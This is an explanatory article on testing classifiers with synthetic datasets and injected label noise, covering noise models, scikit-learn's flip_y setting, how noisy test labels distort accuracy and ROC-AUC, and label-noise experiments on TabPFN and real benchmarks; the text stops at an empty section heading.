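# Testing classifiers on synthetic datasets with injected label noise

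## Label noise and how a synthetic test of it is built

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of examples each labeled with a class. In practice, some of those labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise, and machine learning researchers have studied extensively how much they harm a classifier and how to limit the harm.

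Frénay and Verleysen's survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (2014) groups the causes of label errors into four kinds: the labeller has too little information, the labeller makes a mistake, the classes are a matter of judgement on which experts differ, or the data is garbled during entry or transmission. The survey cites an estimate that encoding errors alone affect around 5% of the entries in real-world databases when nobody takes special measures, and it puts the usual error rate of experts who label spam at 3% to 7%.

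To measure how well a classifier handles label noise, a researcher has to know which labels are wrong, and for real data almost nobody knows this. Researchers therefore tend to take a dataset, assume its labels are correct and add artificial errors, as *Generating the Ground Truth* (2023) describes. With a real dataset that assumption may be false, because the labels probably already contained some unknown errors. A synthetic dataset avoids this problem because the program that creates each example also sets its class.

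*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tests TabPFN, a foundation model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN predicts on a new table in a single pass, without retraining. Hu and Ghelichi generated a two-class dataset of 6,000 rows and increased the share of flipped labels from 0 to 35%. The model's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones, did not fall. They concluded that TabPFN tolerates moderate label corruption. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on details of the test's construction that are easy to get wrong.

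### Clean labels, noisy labels and robustness

An example's clean label is its correct class. Its noisy label is the class recorded in the dataset, which may or may not be correct. The noise rate is the share of examples whose noisy label differs from the clean one. Label noise changes only the recorded class. If a clerk records an ill patient as healthy, the patient is still ill and their test results are unchanged.

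A classifier is robust to label noise if its performance drops little as the noise rate rises. The direct way to measure this is to train the same classifier on several copies of one training set, each with more wrong labels than the last, and score every trained version on the same test examples with clean labels. Stable performance is meaningful only if the classifier performs well at the lowest noise rate, because a classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer also loses nothing as noise increases.

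Theorists define noise tolerance more strictly. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) defines a loss function (the penalty that training tries to minimise) as noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises the expected penalty under noisy labels also minimises it under clean ones. This definition concerns expected values, in effect unlimited data, so a method that meets it can still lose accuracy when trained on a few hundred noisy rows.

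Label noise is distinct from problems with the features, which are the input variables. A feature can be corrupted, as when a faulty instrument adds error to a measurement, or irrelevant, meaning that it carries no information about the class. Frénay and Verleysen report evidence that wrong labels are potentially more harmful than corrupted features, because an example has many features but only one label, and some features matter little while the label always matters. They note an exception for decision trees when many features are corrupted.

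Hu and Ghelichi test random features and wrong labels separately, although the "noise" in their title covers both. In the feature test, they kept 2 informative features and 1,500 rows, and widened the table from 4 to 512 columns by adding random numbers, without changing the labels. In the label test, they fixed the table at 16 columns, 2 informative and 14 random, and flipped labels. Good results in the first test are no evidence about the second, because a model can be excellent at ignoring useless columns and still be misled by wrong labels.

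### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Injecting label errors requires a rule for choosing them. K denotes the number of classes, y an example's clean label, ỹ its noisy label and η the noise rate.

Uniform noise, which many papers call symmetric noise, strikes every example with the same probability, whatever its class or features. When it strikes, each of the other classes is equally likely to become the recorded one:

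P(ỹ = y) = 1 − η

P(ỹ = j) = η / (K − 1) for every class j other than y

Frénay and Verleysen describe the process as tossing a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong and, if it is, rolling a fair die with K − 1 faces to pick the wrong class. The same formula appears in current work such as *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). When η reaches (K − 1)/K, the recorded label is equally likely to be any class, so the labels carry no information. This happens at 50% noise with two classes and at 90% with ten, so 40% noise is severe in a two-class problem but much milder in a ten-class one.

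Class-conditional noise depends on the clean label but on nothing else about the example. Frénay and Verleysen give the case of medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls. Doctors may confirm the disease in patients by biopsy, which is too invasive to use on the controls, so the controls get a weaker test and more of their labels are wrong. A transition matrix describes noise of this kind completely. The entry in row i and column j is P(ỹ = j | y = i), the probability that an example of class i ends up with label j, and every row sums to 1. Here are two such matrices for classes A, B and C:

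| Clean label | Uniform: recorded as A | as B | as C | Class-conditional: recorded as A | as B | as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the classes are equally common, both matrices produce a noise rate of 30%, but they pose different problems. Under the class-conditional matrix, half of class B is mislabelled, mostly as A, while almost all of class A is labelled correctly. The overall rate is an average over classes, weighted by how common each class is, so it can be low even when a rare class has almost no correct labels left.

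Instance-dependent noise is the general case, in which the probability of an error also depends on the example's features x: P(ỹ = j | y = i, x). For example, a radiologist is more likely to mislabel a borderline scan than a clear one. The overall error rate is even less informative here, because it can be close to zero while the errors are concentrated in one small region of the data. Generating realistic noise of this kind is itself a research problem, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reviews several attempts.

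Frénay and Verleysen adapted their names for these types from the statistics of missing data, and the names recur in the literature. They call labels "noisy completely at random" when errors are independent of both the true class and the features, "noisy at random" when the probability of an error depends only on the true class, and "noisy not at random" when it also depends on the features. The term "noisy at random" is misleading because it allows one class to have far more errors than another. Uniform noise is a special case of class-conditional noise, which is a special case of instance-dependent noise. Most experiments use the simplest type. Frénay and Kabán (2014) concede in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, a short companion to the survey, that the literature had not established which type is the most realistic.

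### Accuracy, ROC-AUC and the Bayes classifier

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of test examples it classifies correctly. Most classifiers give each example a score, such as an estimated probability of default, and compare it with a threshold to make a decision, so accuracy depends on the threshold. Accuracy is also a poor guide when one class is rare. If 10% of applicants default, a program that never predicts a default is 90% accurate.

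ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, ROC-AUC does not measure whether they are accurate probabilities. Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 95%, and someone flips 35% of the labels uniformly. The recorded default rate among such applicants falls to 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35, or 63.5%. A classifier that learned these noisy frequencies perfectly would report 63.5% instead of 95%, an error that would matter to a bank that sets interest rates from the scores. The classifier would still rank every applicant correctly, which is one reason uniform noise may do little harm to ROC-AUC.

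Neither measure shows how much a classifier could still improve. A classifier with 80% accuracy may already be at the limit for its data, or 99% may be attainable. The reference point is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given data distribution. For every combination of feature values, it picks the most probable class. It still makes mistakes where the classes overlap, because examples with the same features can belong to different classes. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.

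Computing excess risk requires the true distribution, which real datasets don't come with. A synthetic dataset does if its author recorded it. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the model it studies, trains each classifier on a clean and a corrupted copy of every synthetic training set and reports the excess risk. This separates the difficulty of the task from the damage caused by wrong labels, which accuracy alone mixes together.

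### How make_classification builds a dataset

Many synthetic tests rely on the *make_classification* function in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python. The function's documentation describes roughly the following procedure.

1. The function sets up a hypercube with one dimension for each informative feature, a feature that carries information about the class. Two informative features give a square with 4 corners, three give a cube with 8, and five give a figure with 32. The sides have length 2 × class_sep, where class_sep is a setting that the user chooses.
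2. It places clusters of points on the corners and assigns an equal number of clusters to each class. The points in a cluster follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The function then mixes the informative features linearly, with different random weights in each cluster, so that every cloud of points has its own tilt and stretch.
3. It adds redundant features, which are random linear combinations of the informative ones and contain nothing new.
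4. It adds repeated features, exact copies of columns that it has already made.
5. It fills the remaining columns with random numbers that have no connection to the class.
6. It picks a fraction of the examples, which the setting flip_y controls, and gives them a random class.
7. It shifts and rescales the columns and shuffles the rows and columns.

The default dataset has 100 rows and 20 columns, of which 2 are informative features, 2 are redundant features and 16 are random numbers. Each of the two classes has two clusters, so the four clusters take up the four corners of a square. By default, class_sep is 1 and flip_y is 0.01.

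The class_sep setting controls how hard the problem is before any labels are flipped. Suppose two equally common classes each form one round cluster, the clusters sit on neighbouring corners, and the random mixing of step 2 is left out. The best boundary then runs halfway between the centres, class_sep standard deviations from each. With flip_y at zero, the Bayes classifier errs on about 31% of examples when class_sep is 0.5, 16% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 2. These errors come from overlap between the clusters, not from label noise, because every recorded class is the one from which the program drew the point. An accuracy of 84% when class_sep is 1 is therefore not evidence of label noise.

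The function is based on a program that Isabelle Guyon wrote for a 2003 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The competition was about feature selection, the task of finding the useful columns in a table that has many useless ones. Four of its five datasets came from real applications such as cancer diagnosis and drug discovery. The fifth, Madelon, was artificial. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues explain in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that it posed the problem of choosing features when no single feature is informative by itself.

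The smallest version of that problem is a square whose opposite corners belong to the same class. Neither coordinate alone predicts the class, but the two together determine it. Madelon is a similar problem in five dimensions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008) describes 32 clusters on the corners of a five-dimensional hypercube, with 5 informative features, 15 linear combinations of them and 480 "probes" without predictive power. The parameter list in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) splits the 15 into 5 redundant features and 10 repeated ones (a copy is a trivial linear combination). Each class had 16 clusters of 250 points, and class_sep was 2.

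In the baseline results in Guyon's report, a simple linear classifier got 41% of cases wrong, not much better than guessing. A nearest-neighbour method that used only the 5 informative features, so it did not have to select features, still got 10% wrong. The flip_y setting was 0.01, so wrong labels can account for very little of that 10%. Nearly all of it came from overlapping clusters and the limits of a nearest-neighbour method with 2,000 training examples.

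Guyon designed the generator to hide a few useful columns among hundreds of useless ones. It offers fine control over this, but only one parameter for label noise. Guyon and colleagues found that some of the best entries in the competition used all the features, and they concluded that removing meaningless ones was not critical for good classification. A model that stays accurate as random columns are added is therefore doing what strong methods could already do in 2003.

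### The flip_y setting and the true noise rate

The name flip_y suggests the share of labels that the function flips. It is not that. In the documentation of scikit-learn, flip_y is "the fraction of samples whose class is assigned randomly". A random class can turn out to be the correct one. With K classes that happens once in K draws, so the true noise rate is

η = flip_y × (K − 1) / K

A noise setting of 0.2 reassigns 20% of the labels uniformly at random, but fewer than 20% end up wrong because some are assigned their correct class again. This happens to half of the reassigned labels when there are two classes, which leaves 10% of all labels wrong, and to a tenth of them when there are ten classes, which leaves 18% wrong.

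| flip_y | True noise rate, 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (default) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 13.3% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 26.7% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 66.7% | 90% |

The labels in the bottom row are useless because all of them have been replaced at random. Solving the formula for flip_y shows that a noise rate of η requires a setting of η × K/(K − 1). For example, a two-class test with 35% wrong labels needs a flip_y of 0.7.

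This quirk dates back to the original program. The code in the appendix to Guyon's report selects a fraction flip_y of the examples and, with two classes, adds either 0 or 1 to each selected label with equal probability, so about half of the selected labels stay the same. Madelon's 1% setting therefore produced about 0.5% wrong labels, or about 10 among the 2,000 training examples. For years scikit-learn's documentation described the classes as "randomly exchanged", which most people would read as flipped. Many participants in a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, misread the setting. Lightrun's *flip_y in make_classification is misleading* reproduces the resulting complaint to scikit-learn's developers. In November 2019 the developers decided to reword the documentation and keep the name.

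The same ambiguity appears in research papers unrelated to scikit-learn. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines symmetric noise in words as a flip to a random class with probability η, with the true label among the options. The formula that follows gives the true label a probability of 1 − η, which is correct only if the true label is excluded. For a ten-class problem at η = 0.4, the definition in words gives 36% wrong labels and the formula gives 40%. The gap is small with many classes, but with two classes, which are very common in tests on tabular data, the formula gives twice as many wrong labels. Two studies that both report "20% noise" on a two-class problem may therefore have mislabeled 20% of the data in one case and 10% in the other.

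Even a low overall noise rate can make a large share of a rare class's labels wrong. The function draws replacement labels evenly from all classes, which pulls the recorded proportions towards balance. According to the documentation, class proportions will not exactly match the user's request when flip_y is above zero. In a dataset with 10% positives and a flip_y of 0.2, one label in ten is wrong in each class. The positives that keep their label make up 9% of the dataset, and the negatives mislabelled as positive make up another 9%. The dataset now appears to have 18% positives, and the classifier has to learn the rare class from examples of which half are mislabelled.

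### Corrupting labels before or after the split

A second problem is that make_classification replaces labels while it builds the dataset, before the user splits it into training and test sets, so both sets contain wrong labels. The function returns only the features and the noisy labels, so the user cannot restore the test set's clean labels afterwards.

The effect on accuracy is simple to work out. Let a be the classifier's accuracy against clean labels in a two-class problem with uniform noise at rate η. Against a noisy label, the classifier scores a point when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong:

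measured accuracy = a × (1 − η) + (1 − a) × η

A classifier that never errs has a = 1 and a measured accuracy of 1 − η. With flip_y at 0.2, that is 90%, and no method can be expected to score higher except by chance on a small test set. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 86%. If flip_y rises from 0 to 0.4, the measured accuracy of a perfect classifier falls from 100% to 80%, even if the training noise has no effect on it. This drop can look like sensitivity to training noise, but it comes entirely from errors in the test labels.

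Overlap and noise also combine to lower measured accuracy. In the simplified two-cluster case above, with class_sep at 1, the Bayes classifier is right 84% of the time, but it scores 77% against labels with 10% noise. None of the remaining 23% is the classifier's fault, but a researcher who knew neither accuracy figure couldn't tell.

ROC-AUC behaves in the same way. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the relation

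noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β) / 2

where α is the share of recorded positives that are really negative and β the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. The result covers class-conditional noise, with uniform noise as a special case. If the classes are balanced and 10% of labels are wrong, α and β are both 0.1, and a perfect ranking scores 0.90. If positives are rare, the ceiling is much lower. In the example with 10% positives and a flip_y of 0.2, α is 0.5 and β about 0.01, so a perfect ranking scores roughly 0.74, even though the ceiling on accuracy is still 90%.

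The relation also provides a check on the TabPFN result. Hu and Ghelichi report a ROC-AUC of 0.974 on their baseline dataset, which has no injected noise. A classifier of that quality would score about 0.64 against balanced test labels of which 35% were wrong. Their curve stayed flat and high up to 35% noise, which is possible only if the test labels were clean, so it reflects the model's predictions rather than an artefact of the scoring.

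Noisy test labels do less damage when the aim is only to rank methods. Menon and colleagues show that the scorer with the highest AUC on noisy labels also has the highest AUC on clean ones, because noisy AUC is a linear function of clean AUC with a positive slope. But the noise shrinks the gaps between methods. With balanced classes, a 5-point difference becomes 4 points at 10% noise and 1.5 points at 35%, which may be too small to detect with a modest test set. The argument also assumes that, within each true class, label errors are independent of the classifier's errors. Randomly injected flips satisfy this assumption by construction, but real label errors may not. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5%. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, its measured error rate can be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how often the filter and the labellers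 misclassify the same emails.

The remedy is to generate the data with flip_y at zero, split it, and only then corrupt the training labels. *Beyond Realism* (2026), a study of how to evaluate artificially generated data, explicitly runs make_classification with no label noise, divides the result into four equal sets and corrupts the labels in one. *Confidence HNC* (2025), which proposes a noise-robust method, also corrupts only the training labels, but on a larger scale. It varies the sample size, number of features, class balance, clusters per class, separation and cluster layout to produce 540 settings, and generates four datasets from each, 2,160 in all. It then holds out 20% of every dataset and flips 20% or 30% of the remaining labels within each class. The paper's list of settings does not include flip_y. If the default of 0.01 applied, about 0.5% of the test labels were also wrong,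 too few to matter compared with 20% or 30% noise in the training labels.

Cleanlab, a Python library for finding label errors, includes a module for the corruption step that takes clean labels and a transition matrix and returns noisy labels. According to the documentation of Cleanlab's *noise_generation*, the output matches the requested matrix exactly. Flipping each label independently at random matches it only on average, so 100 training examples with a 10% noise rate could easily end up with anywhere from 7 to 13 wrong labels. Cleanlab's matrices have the clean label in the columns, so each column sums to 1, whereas in Frénay and Verleysen's convention each row sums to 1. A user who moves an asymmetric matrix between the two conventions without transposing it injects different noise from what they intended, or gets an invalid matrix.

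Researchers must also decide whether to corrupt the labels in the validation set, the data set aside for tuning a method's settings. Frénay and Verleysen warn that tuning on noisy labels can pick settings that are not the best for clean data, and they call this an open problem that the literature seldom mentions. Tuning on clean validation labels avoids the problem, but it gives the method information that is unavailable when all the labels are suspect. Corrupting the validation labels along with the training labels is closer to practice. The final test labels should stay clean in either case.

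Researchers who agree on how to build a good test can still disagree about what it shows. Some think controlled synthetic data is the best available way to learn how a classifier responds to wrong labels. Others accept the method but object to inferring robustness from one dataset with one group of settings. The most sceptical think real labelling errors differ so much from injected ones that success on injected errors is little evidence of success on real ones.

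## The case for testing on synthetic data

To find out how wrong labels affect a classifier, a researcher would ideally compare two datasets that differ only in their labels, and measure the outcome precisely enough to trust a small difference. Real data rarely allow this. A dataset with many labelling errors usually differs from a cleaner one in other ways, such as subject, size and class overlap.

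A generator removes these obstacles. It supplies clean labels and lets the researcher raise the noise rate while holding everything else fixed, draw as many test examples as computing time allows, and calculate the error of the Bayes classifier. De Vries and Thierens note in *Generating the Ground Truth* that Langley argued for controllable artificial data as early as 1988.

### TabPFN on two simulated problems

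The label-noise experiment in *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan, Tian and Li) uses all of these advantages. Its data come from two models, M1 and M2, that Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) devised for their mostly theoretical study, *Classification with imperfect training labels*.

Under M1, 90% of examples belong to class 1 and 10% to class 0. Within each class, the five features follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Only the first feature carries information about the class, with a mean of 1.5 in class 1 and −1.5 in class 0. The Bayes classifier assigns an example to class 1 if that feature is above about −0.73, and it misclassifies 3.37% of examples.

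Under M2, all five features take values evenly between 0 and 1, and the first two determine the probability of class 1:

P(class 1) = min{4(x₁ − ½)² + 4(x₂ − ½)², 1}

If the first two features are plotted on a square, class 1 never occurs at the centre and always occurs near the corners. The best boundary is a circle with a radius of about 0.35, and even the Bayes classifier gets 19.6% of cases wrong. An accuracy of 80% is therefore close to the best possible under M2, but under M1 it is worse than always predicting class 1. Excess risk makes the two problems comparable because it subtracts the Bayes error from the classifier's error.

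In each round, Zhang and colleagues generated a training set and 10,000 test examples, corrupted a copy of the training set with uniform label noise at rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and fitted three classifiers to both the clean and noisy versions. The classifiers were TabPFN, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). k-NN gives a new example the majority label among the k most similar training examples. The researchers chose k by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data to see which value worked best. LDA assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread and draws a straight boundary between the two classes. The researchers scored all six fitted models against clean test labels and averaged the excess risk over 1,000 rounds.

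Those numbers make the experiment precise. For a classifier with an error rate of 3.4%, the standard error from a single test set of 10,000 is about 0.18 percentage points, and averaging over 1,000 independent test sets brings it below 0.01. A real table with 1,000 rows for testing would give a standard error of almost 0.6 points, large enough to hide most of the effects described below.

With clean labels and more than 2,000 training examples, TabPFN did as well as the Bayes classifier under both models. With 30% of labels wrong, it nearly matched the Bayes classifier when trained on at least 5,000 examples. k-NN performed fairly well with light noise under M2 but was less robust than TabPFN elsewhere. LDA did badly under M2 with or without noise because its straight-line boundary can't approximate a circle, and noise worsened its performance under M1.

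Zhang and colleagues still describe TabPFN as robust at 40% noise, but with small training sets its excess risk was much higher than at 30%. Such a jump is to be expected, because right labels outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points at 30% noise but by only 20 at 40% noise, so a classifier needs far more examples to find the same pattern. Under a formula that Cannings and colleagues derived for k-NN, with five features, a suitable k and a large training set, noise multiplies the excess risk by 1.2 at 10% noise, 2.3 at 30% and 4.2 at 40%. TabPFN works differently from k-NN, so these factors are only a rough guide.

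TabPFN's result on M1 is the more impressive one because M1 satisfies LDA's assumptions exactly, which should make LDA hard to beat. Statisticians usually expect a method that assumes the right form for the data to learn quickly from clean labels but be vulnerable to noise, and a method that averages over neighbours to withstand noise but need more data. TabPFN learned at least as efficiently as LDA from clean labels and withstood noise better than k-NN. The paper also lists support vector machines, another standard classifier, among the methods that TabPFN beats, but the experiment did not include one. All the results are for TabPFNv2, and its developers have since released three newer versions.

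### Why discriminant analysis fails under M1

A simulation can explain LDA's failure under M1 in detail because every step of the failure can be calculated. LDA estimates the size, mean and spread of each class from the recorded labels. With 30% uniform noise, 27% of all examples belong to the common class but are labeled rare, and only 7% belong to the rare class and are labeled correctly. Examples labeled rare therefore make up 34% of the dataset, and about four-fifths of them belong to the common class.

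These mixtures distort all of LDA's estimates. For the rare class, the estimated mean of the first feature is 0.88 instead of −1.5. The estimated share of the common class is 66% instead of 90%, and the estimated variance is 1.76 instead of 1. The distortions partly offset each other, but the boundary is still at −1.30 instead of −0.73. More data does not help, because the estimates converge to the wrong values.

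Cannings and colleagues derived a formula for the error rate that LDA approaches as the training set grows. For M1 with 30% noise it gives 4.4%, against 3.37% for the Bayes classifier. This difference of about one point falls on the rare class, where the Bayes classifier misses 22% of cases and the noisy LDA misses 42%. With 10% noise the formula gives 3.40%, which is almost the Bayes rate. Zhang and colleagues write that LDA "exhibits no robustness under M1". For large training sets, that is fair at 30% noise but too strong at 10%.

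The failure also depends on the class balance. When both classes are equally common, the distortions cancel by symmetry and LDA converges on the right boundary. Cannings and colleagues tested this case with two features, and LDA performed well even with 30% of labels wrong. With a generator, a researcher can change only the class balance and quickly see how it affects LDA's robustness to uniform noise. A balanced real dataset and an unbalanced one would differ in many other ways that might explain the result.

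Simulation can also confirm results that few people would believe from real data alone. Cannings and colleagues proved that some label noise improves k-NN. If errors near the boundary fall mainly on examples that look like the other class, the recorded label matches the more probable class more often than the true label does. For one such noise pattern, they predicted an excess risk of 0.92 times its clean-label value, and simulations agreed well.

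### Errors already present in real datasets

The usual alternative is to inject noise into a real dataset. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong and an experimenter, who doesn't know this, flips 20% of all the labels at random. Some of the flips correct existing errors, so the new noise rate is 0.10 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 26%. The noise rose from 10% to 26%, but the experimenter's chart shows it rising from 0% to 20%, and nobody can correct the chart without knowing the starting rate.

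*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the best-known count of label errors, covering the test data of ten standard image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example (or, for two very large datasets, a random sample of the flagged examples). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). Among the text datasets, it was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. These figures are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the examples that the software had not flagged.

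Later work has revised the figure for ImageNet, the most widely used image benchmark. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these new labels with an independent relabelling from 2020.

| Estimate for ImageNet's validation set | Method | Wrong labels |
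|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers review flagged images | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Experts review samples of flagged and unflagged images | about 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Trained annotators relabel every image | about 12% |
| Guo | Count based on the 2026 relabelling, without images marked unsure | 11.1% |
| Guo | Count based on the 2020 relabelling | 15.7% |

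Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The experts' 20% includes images that show two objects but are labelled with only one. Without those images, their figure is roughly 9%, close to the figures for the 2026 relabelling, which accepts an original label if the object appears anywhere in the picture.

But part of the disagreement is about the images themselves. Guo found that the two relabellings agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Volkov and colleagues report that their annotators kept finding cases the instructions did not cover, and conclude that nobody can label a dataset of this size properly in one pass. In an earlier case study of difficult images on which their annotators and the language model GPT-4o disagreed, the annotators adopted the model's answer about half the time. Careful relabelling therefore takes a lot of work and still leaves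 doubt about the baseline, whereas a generator's labels are correct by construction.

The argument is weaker for datasets with few errors. In CIFAR-10, another standard image dataset, Northcutt and colleagues found 0.5% wrong labels and Guo found 0.8%, based on about 50 human votes per image. Unknown errors in 0.8% of the labels hardly matter when an experiment injects 20% label noise.

The location of existing label errors also matters. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabeled. When strong classifiers are close to the limit of a benchmark, a good part of their measured error may come from the labels, which makes a small drop after noise injection hard to interpret.

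It is less clear whether errors in test labels lead researchers to choose the wrong classifier. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. Unlike random flips, systematic errors in the test labels can change the order of the classifiers if there are enough of them. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images with a clear correction made up about 9% of the test set instead of 3%.

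The baseline problem also affects current work on tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduces a tabular foundation model that competes with TabPFN and tests the model's resistance to label noise on six two-class datasets from TabArena, a benchmark of real tables. To start with reasonably clean labels, it uses datasets on which some method had achieved a very high ROC-AUC. It then replaces between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. TabICLv2 tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods.

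A very high ROC-AUC suggests that a dataset has few wrong labels, but it also means that the classes are easy to tell apart. A dataset with perfect labels and overlapping classes would not have been selected, so the test covers only easy problems. As with flip_y, the noise setting overstates the share of wrong labels. If the replacement labels came evenly from the two classes, the highest setting, 50%, made only about 25% of the labels wrong. With a generator, the experimenter could have set class overlap and label noise separately.

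### Clean labels from a real table

The most common objection to simulated data is that they are too simple. M1 has one informative feature and M2 has two. Real tables have skewed and correlated columns, odd clusters and interactions that nobody would think to program. De Vries and Thierens accept this objection, and *Generating the Ground Truth* presents their answer, a framework called SYNLABEL. It keeps the features of a real table and replaces only the labels:

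1. Take a real table, including its imperfect labels, and train a classifier on it.
2. Declare the trained classifier to be the ground-truth function, the rule that defines the correct class.
3. Discard the original labels and use the classifier's predictions for the same rows as the new clean labels.

The new labels contain no errors because the classifier's output defines the correct label. However, the dataset no longer describes the original problem. If a classifier trained on hospital records labels a patient healthy, the patient counts as healthy in the new dataset, even if the patient was ill. This would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool, but it is harmless when comparing how methods respond to noise, provided that the new problem is about as complicated as a real one.

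A ground-truth function of this kind gives every row one certain class. In practice the available features often don't settle the matter, because something relevant was never recorded. SYNLABEL imitates this through feature hiding, which turns each certain label into a soft label, a list of probabilities for the classes. The researcher picks some features to hide, keeps a row's visible features v fixed, and draws m plausible sets of values h₁, …, hₘ for the hidden ones. The ground-truth function f classifies every combination, and the soft label records how often each class came up:

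P(class c) = (1/m) × (number of draws j for which f(v, hⱼ) = c)

Suppose a ground-truth function for loan defaults uses income and existing debt, and the researcher hides the debt. For one applicant, the researcher draws 100 plausible debts, and the function predicts default for 70 of them. The applicant's soft label is then 70% default and 30% repayment. Drawing hidden values based on the visible features, such as debts typical of people with the applicant's income, usually leaves less uncertainty in the label than ignoring those features.

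De Vries and Thierens tried this on the Vehicle Silhouette dataset, which has 18 features and four classes. Their ground-truth function was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In the main comparison, they hid the 13 least important features. This moved an average of 45% of the probability away from the clean class, so labels drawn at random from the soft labels would be wrong 45% of the time. They then adjusted a uniform and a class-conditional transition matrix to produce the same average shift.

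The three methods produced quite different labels at the same noise rate. The average entropy of the soft labels, a measure of uncertainty that can reach 1.39 with four classes, was 0.90 with feature hiding, 1.18 with uniform noise and 1.15 with class-conditional noise. The uniform and class-conditional matrices made all labels vaguer but left the original pattern of classes visible, so a classifier that averages over neighbours could recover it. Feature hiding left some labels fairly certain and moved others largely to a different class. Whole regions of the data changed class as a result, and such a classifier would learn the wrong class in parts of the data.

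A further experiment on the same dataset supports the argument about contaminated baselines. De Vries and Thierens applied a transition matrix to labels that were already uncertain because of hidden features. The total uncertainty was smaller than the sum of the two sources measured separately, because injected noise adds less uncertainty to a label that is already uncertain. With two classes, for example, a 20% chance of a flip lowers the probability of a label that was certain from 100% to 80%, but it lowers a probability of 60% only to 56%. Someone who has only the final dataset cannot separate the injected noise from the uncertainty that was there before.

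### Do a random forest's labels favour tree-based classifiers?

Using a trained model as the ground truth can favour classifiers that resemble it. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so the boundaries of a random forest consist of many small steps parallel to the axes. Another tree-based classifier can reproduce these boundaries exactly, while a linear model or a smooth neural network can only approximate them. If boosted trees performed best on forest-labelled data, this might be only because they resemble the forest.

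De Vries and Thierens acknowledge that the properties of the dataset depend on the chosen model. They write that a linear ground truth would probably be too simple and that an overfitted neural network might be too complicated. They chose not to compare classifiers on their data, so their experiments don't show how large the advantage for trees would be.

A second problem, which they do not discuss, is that a forest of fully grown trees reproduces nearly all the labels it learned from, including the wrong ones. If the forest then labels the same rows, many of the original errors become official clean labels. They now count as correct by definition, but they are still isolated exceptions that no sensible classifier would predict. Limiting the depth of the trees, or labelling rows the forest has not seen, would reduce this problem.

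The bias towards trees is harder to remove but fairly easy to test for. A researcher can label the same table with a forest, a neural network and a linear model, and check whether the methods rank the same each time. Comparing each classifier's performance under noise with its performance on clean labels also helps, but only partly, since a classifier that fits the ground truth easily may also tolerate more label errors. A known bias can even be useful. M1 favours LDA by design, which is why TabPFN's good result there is convincing. It would be similarly convincing if a linear model held up better than boosted trees on forest-labelled data, which favours trees.

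Only TabPFN's developers can fully check it for this kind of bias, because its pretraining datasets are proprietary. The model learned from about 130 million synthetic datasets, whose labels came from networks of variables linked by small neural networks or decision trees. Forest-labelled data may therefore suit TabPFN as well, and so may M1 and M2. Zhang and colleagues, who could not find out what the pretraining datasets cover, warn that TabPFN may do worse on data unlike those it learned from, and that more training examples may not help. They found this in a linear regression where all 100 features mattered equally. TabPFN did much worse than ordinary least squares, the textbook method, and larger samples did not improve it.

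## The case against inferring robustness from one dataset

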